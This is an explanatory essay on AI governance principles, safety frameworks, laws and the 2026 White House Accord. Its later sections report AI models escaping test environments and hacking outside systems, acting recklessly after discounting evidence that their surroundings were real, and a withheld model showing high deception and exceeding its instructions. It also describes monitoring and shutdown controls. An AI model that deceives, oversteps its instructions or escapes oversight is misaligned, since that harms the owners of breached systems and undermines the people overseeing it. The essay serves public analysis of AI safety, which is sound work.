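# Responsible development, broad access and global cooperation as principles for deploying advanced AI

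## The three principles and where they come from

Responsible development, broad access and global cooperation are principles that AI companies, governments and international bodies invoke when they explain how they intend to handle the most capable AI systems. Responsible development means looking for a system's dangers and reducing them, before and after its release. Broad access means letting many people, firms and countries use the technology. Global cooperation means that developers and states agree on international safety standards and help one another meet them.

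Researchers, companies, the G7 governments and China have all published versions of these principles since 2017, with very different emphasis, but none of the main texts lists exactly these three. Perhaps the closest is a plan by OpenAI, which Digital Watch summarised in *OpenAI outlines roadmap for AI safety, accountability and global cooperation*. OpenAI proposed shared safety principles among the leading developers, public oversight that grows with AI's capabilities, and broad access "within limits defined by society".

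### Models, weights and safeguards

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it by training it further. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The AI Safety Summit's *Bletchley Declaration* (2023) similarly describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A frontier model from two years ago may be ordinary now, so a policy for frontier models covers different models each year.

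Deployment means putting a model to use, whether inside the company that built it or for outsiders. Outsiders can get access in two ways. With hosted access, as with ChatGPT, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, runs the model there and sends users only the answers. The developer can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the whole model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer can't see how they use it, and nobody can recall the copies.

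Stealing a model's weights can have much the same effect as publishing them, so the G7 governments, in their 2023 Hiroshima Process code of conduct, asked developers to keep weights in "an appropriately secure environment with limited access" and to guard against their own insiders.

Safeguards are measures that stop or detect harmful use. A filter may block a request for help in growing a pathogen, monitoring may pick up a suspicious pattern across many conversations, and account checks may establish who is asking. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on what safeguards its developers build and how they test them. This is largely right for hosted models but much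 less true of open-weight ones, because the filters, monitoring and account checks stay on the developer's servers, and someone with the skills can retrain a downloaded model not to refuse.

Some abilities are also hard to filter because they are dual-use, meaning they serve both protection and attack. Finding flaws in software is the standard example. An engineer who wants to repair a flaw and an intruder who wants to exploit it may type exactly the same request. The G7 governments listed offensive cyber capabilities among the risks that developers should test for, but added that such capabilities "could also have useful defensive applications" and might belong in a system.

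### The early texts, 2017 to 2023

The oldest of the main texts is the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 short statements from a conference that year, signed by 1,200 AI and robotics researchers. It already contains all three ideas. Under principle 6, AI systems should be "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime". Under principle 14, AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible". This is not quite a promise of access, since a patient can benefit from a drug that AI helped to discover without ever using the AI. Under principle 5, teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", but this cooperation is between research teams and hardly involves governments.

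OpenAI's mission statement for 2016 and 2017 also included the aim that AI's benefits be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible", according to Fortune (2026), which reviewed the organisation's filings. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI turned that aim into commitments. It gave its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power".

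The Charter's pledge on cooperation was unusual for a company. OpenAI worried that the final stage before AGI would become a race with no time for precautions. So it pledged to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

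Governments became involved in 2023, when the European Commission published the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* on 30 October. The code is voluntary guidance, meant for use while governments worked out more lasting rules. Most of its eleven actions concern responsible development. Under the code, developers should test their systems at several checkpoints, especially before deployment, and share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to bypass safeguards. Little of the code concerns access. The G7 governments asked developers to prioritise problems such as climate, health and education and to support digital literacy, but nothing in the code commits a company to letting anyone use a model.

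The Bletchley Declaration followed within days, at the AI Safety Summit in Britain on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to it, as did the European Union. The declaration gives developers of frontier AI "a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety of these AI systems". Because many of the risks are international by nature, it calls for states to address them together, and it supports an international network of research on frontier AI safety. It also welcomes policies that help developing countries build their own AI capacity. The verbs are soft throughout ("affirm", "encourage", "resolve"), and apart from a promise to meet again in 2024, the governments made few commitments that anyone could check.

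China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out the country's position in the same year in its *Global AI Governance Initiative*. Its call for AI that "always remains under human control" would fit in any of the other texts, but it demands far more on access. The ministry wants all countries, whatever their size or social system, to have "equal rights to develop and use AI", and the technology to be available to the public on open-source terms. It also opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. It names no country, but the phrase fits American export controls, which require a government permit to send advanced chips abroad.

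By the end of 2023, access had come to mean at least three things: a share of the benefits, the use of a model, and the right and the means to build one. The Chinese version is the hardest to reconcile with what China agreed to at Bletchley. Taken at face value, open-source terms include publishing weights, and a developer who has published the weights of a dangerous model has given up most of the means of meeting that "particularly strong responsibility".

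### The statements of 2026

OpenAI's newer texts give access a central place. In *Our principles*, dated 26 April, chief executive Sam Altman (2026) set out five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He described a choice between a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and one in which that power is decentralised among people. He wants OpenAI to get "truly general AI" to as many people as it can. The list covers safety under empowerment, where OpenAI accepts a duty to minimise harm, and under resilience, where it undertakes to work with other companies, governments and society on risks that no single developer can handle, such as a model that makes it easier to create a new pathogen. Five weeks later, OpenAI (2026) made the same list the basis of its lobbying in a public policy agenda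 that included support for common international standards.

All three ideas appear in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), dated 8 June. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that everyone should be able to use AI "as much as they need", wherever and however they need it, and listed a personal AGI for everyone on Earth among the company's three main goals. They also wrote that powerful systems must stay safe and subject to human control, and they backed an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts. But even this text does not present the three principles as a set. The other two goals are an automated AI researcher and faster economic growth, and a reader has to pick the principles out of the surrounding text.

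Anthropic's comparable statement covers responsible development and cooperation but not broad access. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities in three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, developers in democracies would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote more about sharing money than about sharing use of the models. He suggested wage insurance and, if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, long-term income support.

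Google describes responsible deployment as a lifecycle, "not a single event", that runs from the earliest research to monitoring after launch. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) presents this work as applying the company's own AI Principles to its products and research.

### What OpenAI changed between 2018 and 2026

OpenAI is the only developer here with full statements of principle from both the start and the end of the period. The obvious difference between them is the pledge to give way to a safer rival. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, compared the two and found that the new one doesn't mention the pledge. In its place, Altman wrote that OpenAI expects periods in which it will have to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" until they have sufficiently solved serious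 safety problems, "before proceeding further with our work".

Desmarais concluded that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That may well be true in practice, but omitting a promise from a new document does not withdraw it. The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, and Altman did not mention it in April. In the 2018 Charter, OpenAI named a trigger for stepping aside and accepted that it alone might have to stop competing. The 2026 text has no trigger, but unlike the Charter, it allows that OpenAI might hold back its own work until a problem is solved, regardless of who is ahead.

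By November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed that AI developers agree on shared limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They argued that without shared rules, cautious developers fall behind. In September, after an AI agent got out of a closed test environment, OpenAI had suspended the training and testing of its strongest models, at what it called "a real competitive cost". The Charter contains the same concern about a race, but a different remedy. Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

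OpenAI's position on limits to access has changed more subtly. Its 2018 Charter promised broad benefit, but its closest provision on access concerned publication. OpenAI was then publishing most of its research and expected to publish less as safety and security concerns grew. In 2026 it expected limits to loosen over time, with Altman writing that OpenAI will err on the side of caution while it is uncertain and relax constraints as evidence comes in. He cited GPT-2, an early language model whose weights OpenAI had been nervous about releasing. He now calls that worry misplaced, but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems step by step so that society can adapt.

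Altman left open the possibility that OpenAI may limit access to AI for the sake of safety. Under the heading of adaptability, he wrote that he can imagine periods in which OpenAI has to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". He uses "empowerment" to mean users' freedom to do what they like with capable AI, and "resilience" to mean the effort to find and withstand AI's dangers. This is a candid admission from a company that wants to put general AI in as many hands as possible. Altman promised to be open about when, how and why the principles change, but he did not say what evidence would justify the trade or whose access OpenAI would limit first.

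### Why a principle is not a rule

A rule specifies what to do when its conditions are met. Amodei proposes one in his policy essay. If a developer trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power, a qualified third party would have to test it for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. If the risk proved unacceptable, the government could block the release. People will have to argue about which risks are unacceptable, but the duty to test is clear because it depends only on whether the model exceeds the computing threshold.

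A principle is a reason for a choice, but other reasons can outweigh it. A company can hold a model back for safety without breaking the principle of broad access, if it decides that safety matters more in that case. This makes principles easy to endorse and very hard to violate, which may be part of their appeal. The Charter's pledge to assist a rival is the closest OpenAI came to a rule in these texts, because it included a condition and a required act, but the company still left the details to "case-by-case agreements".

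Suppose a developer finishes a model that finds software flaws better than any earlier model. Responsible development is a reason to withhold it until testers know what it can do. Broad access is a reason to release it, because hospitals and small firms have flaws to repair and no security team. Global cooperation is a reason to share it with other governments, though some might use it to break into the others' networks. All three reasons are sound, and none ranks above the others. Even a single belief can support opposing choices. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the text behind the November proposal, presents the conviction that AI should empower people as both the reason to keep building and "the reason to place limits" on superintelligence.

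The three principles therefore can't settle a decision until someone chooses which one gives way, and the texts disagree about who should choose. Altman wants key decisions about AI to be made through democratic processes as well as by developers. Amodei would give governments the power to block a release. China's foreign ministry supports discussions within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. For now, the companies that hold the model weights mostly make this choice, and critics object to that. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public.

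## What responsible development requires

Responsible development is a set of duties that people outside the developer can check. The developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests for them before anyone uses the model, and matches its safeguards to the results. It also protects the model's weights, monitors use, reports incidents, gives independent assessors access, and slows or stops when its safeguards fall short. No official text defines the term exactly this way, but most current frameworks and laws contain some version of these duties.

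Responsible development requires more than good intentions, because nobody outside a company can inspect them. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The executives may have been sincere about safety, but outsiders had no way to tell.

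Responsible development requires more than obeying the law, and OpenAI also treats legal compliance as a minimum. It wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, to meet baseline legal requirements, and it keeps its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go further.

A developer could perform every duty well and still release a model that causes harm, because tests can miss problems and users often find better ways to draw out a model's abilities after its release. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a one-off capability test as a lower bound on what a model can do.

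### Frameworks and laws

Most of these duties began in safety frameworks, the published rules in which a developer links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the format. Anthropic adopted the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed.

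California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act then built on the same format. They require the largest developers to publish a framework but leave most of its contents to them. California can also fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which makes the developer's voluntary promises enforceable. New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, with mandatory safety duties and penalties of up to $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul replaced most of the text with language close to California's, according to *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*.

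The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. According to thezvi's *The Week in AI Governance*, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI committed to the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Code of practice (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
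| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

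### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

A threshold sets in advance how capable a model must be before stricter safeguards apply. Without one, a company can decide that its test results are acceptable after seeing them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. It has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to The Decoder, a High model needs safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach that level.

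Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its framework, they also cover harmful manipulation and models that might undermine human control. Anthropic's threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI progress became important in November.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Companies that sign the EU code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Under both, however, developers choose their own thresholds.

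Developers need to test a model before internal use as well as before release, since it can do damage from inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures before restoring limited access. For Astra, it added a compulsory alignment test before wider internal use, to check whether a model behaves as intended and accepts human oversight.

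The other two developers cover internal use differently. Google DeepMind reviews a written safety case, an argument with evidence that the risks are acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached a threshold. It does the same before large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. Anthropic publishes risk reports every few months. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they assess risks before they release a model or use it extensively themselves. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use.

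Matching safeguards to test results takes the most judgement. According to OpenAI's 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the company did not say how sure it must be that the safeguards work, and so did not commit itself to much.

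OpenAI's 2026 framework partly addresses this objection. The company won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level until it has added further safeguards. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. It may treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule that out. But OpenAI still decides what "acceptable" means. Companies that sign the EU code also define acceptable risk for themselves, although they have to set their criteria in advance.

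### Weights, monitoring and incidents

OpenAI protects the weights of unreleased models by encrypting them, logging access and requiring more than one person to approve access. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protection, meant to stop well-organised criminals but not the most sophisticated state attackers. Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for each capability threshold. SB 53 and the EU code require developers to address security. This duty is the hardest for the public to check because some of the details have to stay secret.

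Monitoring has changed most in 2026. Before the summer, OpenAI concentrated on internal deployments and its largest training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a wider system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, which is a lot for a company to give up while competing with other developers.

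OpenAI updated its account in November with *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, stops the work automatically if a model reaches the internet, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. These details are useful because an assessor could test them.

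A developer's duty to report incidents depends on what counts as an incident. OpenAI's response plan covers more kinds of incident than the law requires it to report. Google DeepMind aims to inform governments when a model reaches a threshold and poses a serious risk that the company has not contained. SB 53 has a narrow list of "critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The list also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

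### Outside assessors and the duty to stop

Independent assessors let the public rely on more than a company's own account. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations to examine the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols provide for a secure on-site workplace, conversations with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and publication. In September, Anthropic promised outside evaluators similar access, and it has let METR see internal data. Google DeepMind leaves outside evaluation largely to its own judgement.

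SB 53 only requires developers to disclose how much they use outside assessors. The EU code is stricter. Its signatories must normally bring in independent evaluators unless a model is demonstrably similar to a safe one or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

The last duty, and the most expensive, is to hold back systems that lack adequate safeguards. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), promises that the company will "slow or stop the development or deployment of systems we cannot sufficiently safeguard". Anthropic pledged in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards were not ready, but it dropped that unilateral pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would consider a delay if it was leading the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Google DeepMind releases a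 model that has reached a threshold only after the safety case is approved.

California's SB 53 does not generally require companies to stop, but a company that writes such a duty into its framework has to keep it. Signatories of the EU code agree to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable, and under the AI Act the European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. New York's lawmakers dropped the mandatory safety duties in their bill when they accepted Governor Hochul's version. Those duties were the closest either state came to legally requiring developers to stop.

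### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out its four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to ensure that models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
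2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of them and see that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’* that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Stan also relayed reports that Zuckerberg had proposed the accord and circulated the draft.

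The four layers are sensible, and some resemble what banks do to control financial risk. They cover monitoring, assessors and part of the duty to match safeguards to risks. They set no thresholds and don't require signatories to tell the public about an incident or to stop training. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) pointed out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that some of the signatories were already using these layers in some form.

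Critics call the accord self-regulation because the companies design the controls, choose the auditor and face no penalty. Trump described it similarly, praising "tremendous self-policing" and calling the text "morally binding". It has no timeline or stated consequences for companies that ignore it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) collected angrier reactions.

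Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "race dynamics" would reduce the harm. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with room to innovate, including on safety. Zuckerberg and Amodei called it a start. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law. If Congress does so, the accord could be a useful draft.

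### How companies have kept earlier promises

The accord has a precedent in the voluntary safety commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to research AI's risks to society and reward outsiders who report flaws, among other commitments. Experts warned at the time that the agreement lacked enforcement power, as Tech Brew (2023) reported. Nine more companies joined later.

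*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) scored the 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The researchers could score only public evidence, so a company that protected its weights well but never described how would still get a zero. But outsiders are supposed to be able to check whether companies meet this duty, so not disclosing anything is itself a failure. The researchers recommended that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that others can verify.

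The Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 *AI Safety Index* covers safety practices in general, not only whether companies kept their promises. Outside experts graded seven companies using 33 indicators. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that could threaten human existence. Expert grades are more subjective than a rubric, but in both studies the best companies are well ahead of the average and still short of what they promise. Both studies predate the accord and the incidents of 2026.

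### Models that left their test environments

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI did not name. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Meta also disclosed an incident.

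Anthropic explained its four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a human configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models made this mistake worse by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but still judged the behaviour misaligned.

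OpenAI's response also points to weaknesses on its own side. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable, cut back standing privileges, put stronger barriers between risky work and the internet, and extended monitoring to runs it had not covered. A company that had fully met the duties to test and monitor would probably have had most of these measures in place already.

To their credit, the companies did disclose, but the law gave the victims little protection. A break-in that injures nobody would probably fall outside California's list of critical safety incidents. The EU code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but signatories send those reports to regulators, not to the company whose systems the model entered. Lehane has since called for a law requiring developers to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security their model circumvents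 during development or testing, if the model materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. This would be an improvement because the victim may be the only party able to limit the damage.

### The risk report that understated acceleration

Anthropic's August risk report covered, among other things, how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In November, METR concluded that the report had understated this effect. METR had access to internal data for a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of this faster improvement to AI helping with the research.

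The speed-up is directly relevant to Anthropic's policy, which has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. On 10 November, five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

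Anthropic meets the definition fairly well in this case. It had published a threshold and a report, and it gave outsiders enough access to identify the report's shortcomings. An underestimate is not necessarily dishonest, and SB 53 exempts statements about risk that a company makes reasonably and in good faith. But the public could not see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic redacted on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. That may be a legitimate reason. Readers are better off than before because they can rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, but they still can't check the estimate themselves.

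### The paused run and the withheld model

OpenAI has the clearest record of pausing training. After the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, it paused reinforcement learning (a training stage in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs. This may have been the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

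On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back, as reported in TheWrap's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

Both decisions fit the duty to stop. Withholding the model is the stronger evidence, because OpenAI gave up a finished product close to its launch date. It is harder to say how much OpenAI lost by pausing, or whether two weeks was long enough. No outsider could confirm at the time what OpenAI had switched off, because its embedded assessors only arrived in November. OpenAI confirmed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. A careful company could do better by committing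 to announce such decisions, with reasons, before the press reports them.

Anthropic said it did not need a similar pause because its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That claim is hard to accept as it stands, because Anthropic had already begun to disclose break-ins by its own models.

### Should a careful developer keep pace with careless rivals?

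The most serious challenge to the duty to stop is an argument Anthropic gave when it rewrote its policy in February. It argued that if one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. The careful developer will lose its ability to do safety research on the best models, and with it much of its influence, so it should keep up. Google DeepMind makes the milder point in its framework that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless every developer adopts them.

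The argument assumes that rivals will build equally capable models anyway. This is plausible, since OpenAI's pause did not halt the industry and Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier. But every leading company can make the same assumption about the others, and then they all race, even if none of them is careless. The assumption is also about whether a capability will arrive, when the more practical question is often how soon. A few months' delay can be very useful if the developer uses it to build a monitoring system that it lacked. Defenders of the argument can answer that a company acting alone can cause only a short delay, which is a reason for rivals to make agreements.

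A second assumption is that influence depends on being at the frontier. This is at least partly true for research. OpenAI found new failures in its long-running model because it had such a model to study. In politics the evidence is mixed. Amodei got a seat at the White House, but the accord he signed contained no limit on the pace of development, and Zuckerberg, whose company had refused to sign the EU code, reportedly did most of the drafting. A place at the frontier gives influence to careful and less careful companies alike. METR came up with the idea for safety frameworks without training frontier models. Supporters can fairly reply that a leading company had to adopt the idea first, but that company hardly had to be ahead of everyone else.

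A careful developer must also stay careful under pressure, and here the argument looks weakest. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause partly because its rivals had made no such pledge. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to say so publicly and to keep its own protection stronger than the rival's. Each change may be reasonable, but a company that repeatedly adjusts to its rivals could end up with standards close to theirs. A lot of money is also at stake. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Still, competition has not removed all restraint. OpenAI withheld a finished model and said it would delay its own stock market listing until it could make confident safety decisions.

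Finally, the benefit of the company's influence has to exceed the harm it does by speeding up the race. METR's estimate is a concern here, because a careful developer whose models improve twice as fast as before gives every rival a reason to hurry. Lehane answers that automated researchers can work on alignment as well as capabilities, so each generation of AI helps make the next one safer. That could be right, but a company that relies on this argument should publish how much of its computing power and research effort goes to alignment and how much to capabilities.

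Even if all four assumptions hold, the argument gives a careful developer a reason to train and study models close to the frontier, but not to release one that has failed its tests, since the developer can learn from such a model without selling it. A company that wants to use the argument in good faith could state in advance what evidence would change its mind, such as having weakened a safeguard to match a rival, and let its assessors judge whether that evidence has appeared.

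## What broad access means

Broad access is the principle that more people should share in AI. It is separate from responsible development, since a developer can test a model carefully and still offer it to very few people. Supporters of broad access mean different things by sharing. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found four meanings in how AI companies talk about "democratising" AI: letting more people use it, letting more people build it, spreading the profits, and giving more people influence over its governance.

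Researchers are also vague about the word "democratise". Of the papers in which they promised to democratise something, 59% didn't explain how and 75% didn't explain why, according to *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024).

### Using, building, profiting and governing

Broad access can mean that many people can use AI, or that many can build it. A student who asks a chatbot to explain fractions is using it. Building AI takes computing power, data and skills, and usually an existing model to start from. BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages, was an attempt to share that work. More than 1,000 volunteers built it over a year. The startup Hugging Face coordinated the project, and the French government provided funds.

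Governments can spread the profits from AI through taxes, and companies can commit to giving some away. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, a company would bind itself to donate a meaningful part of its profits in any year they exceeded a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output. Sharing governance means that the people AI affects can influence decisions about its development, release and use, for instance through parliaments or citizens' assemblies chosen by lot.

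OpenAI's aim of a personal AGI for everyone on Earth concerns who can use AI. China's foreign ministry also wants every country to be able to build it, while Amodei's proposals for wage insurance and income support concern how money is distributed.

A policy can widen one kind of access, the use of AI, while narrowing another, a say in its governance. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI argued that AI about as capable as that year's systems "should diffuse everywhere" with little new regulation, and should not face different rules in each of the 50 American states. Suppose Congress agreed and barred the states from regulating AI. Companies could launch one product nationwide at lower cost, so more people would probably use it. But Californians and New Yorkers would lose SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and with them some influence over how developers behave. A defender could answer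 that voters elect Congress too, so the decision would only move to a larger electorate. That answer works only if Congress passes rules of its own.

Many people can also benefit from a technology that only a few are allowed to use. A tool for discovering drugs can also discover toxins, and few people besides pharmaceutical researchers have much use for it. Seger and colleagues suggest that society could let only designated users run such a tool and still make the resulting medicines available to everyone who needs them. They conclude that governance takes precedence over use, development and profit-sharing, because widening any of these is only good if it fits the interests and values of the people it affects. This is mostly convincing, but a majority can vote to keep a useful technology from a minority, so even a democratic procedure needs protections for the people who lose the vote.

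### What a user actually gets

Most company promises of access are about using AI, and two people with access can be able to do very different things with it. The first difference is who can sign up. Altman and Pachocki want to include everyone, but in practice providers set age limits, exclude some countries and reserve some abilities for users they have vetted.

Users also get models of different strength, and people who write software are much more likely to be working with a strong one. Paying users of Anthropic's chat product can choose any of its several classes of Claude models. In its June report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that Opus, then its most capable class, was used in 54% of sessions in its programming tool but only 10% of conversations in its chat and office products.

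Even with the same model, some tasks need far more computing power than others. Anthropic measures this in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Work conversations about building an app use more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth of the median. A free allowance that covers fifteen explanations could therefore run out in a single conversation about building an app.

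OpenAI estimated in 2025 that the cost of a given level of AI ability had dropped about 40-fold a year. This makes last year's AI cheap, but companies generally charge for their more powerful tools, so the best current model may remain too expensive for many people. Altman has cited the need for much cheaper AI infrastructure to justify OpenAI's huge purchases of computing power, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*.

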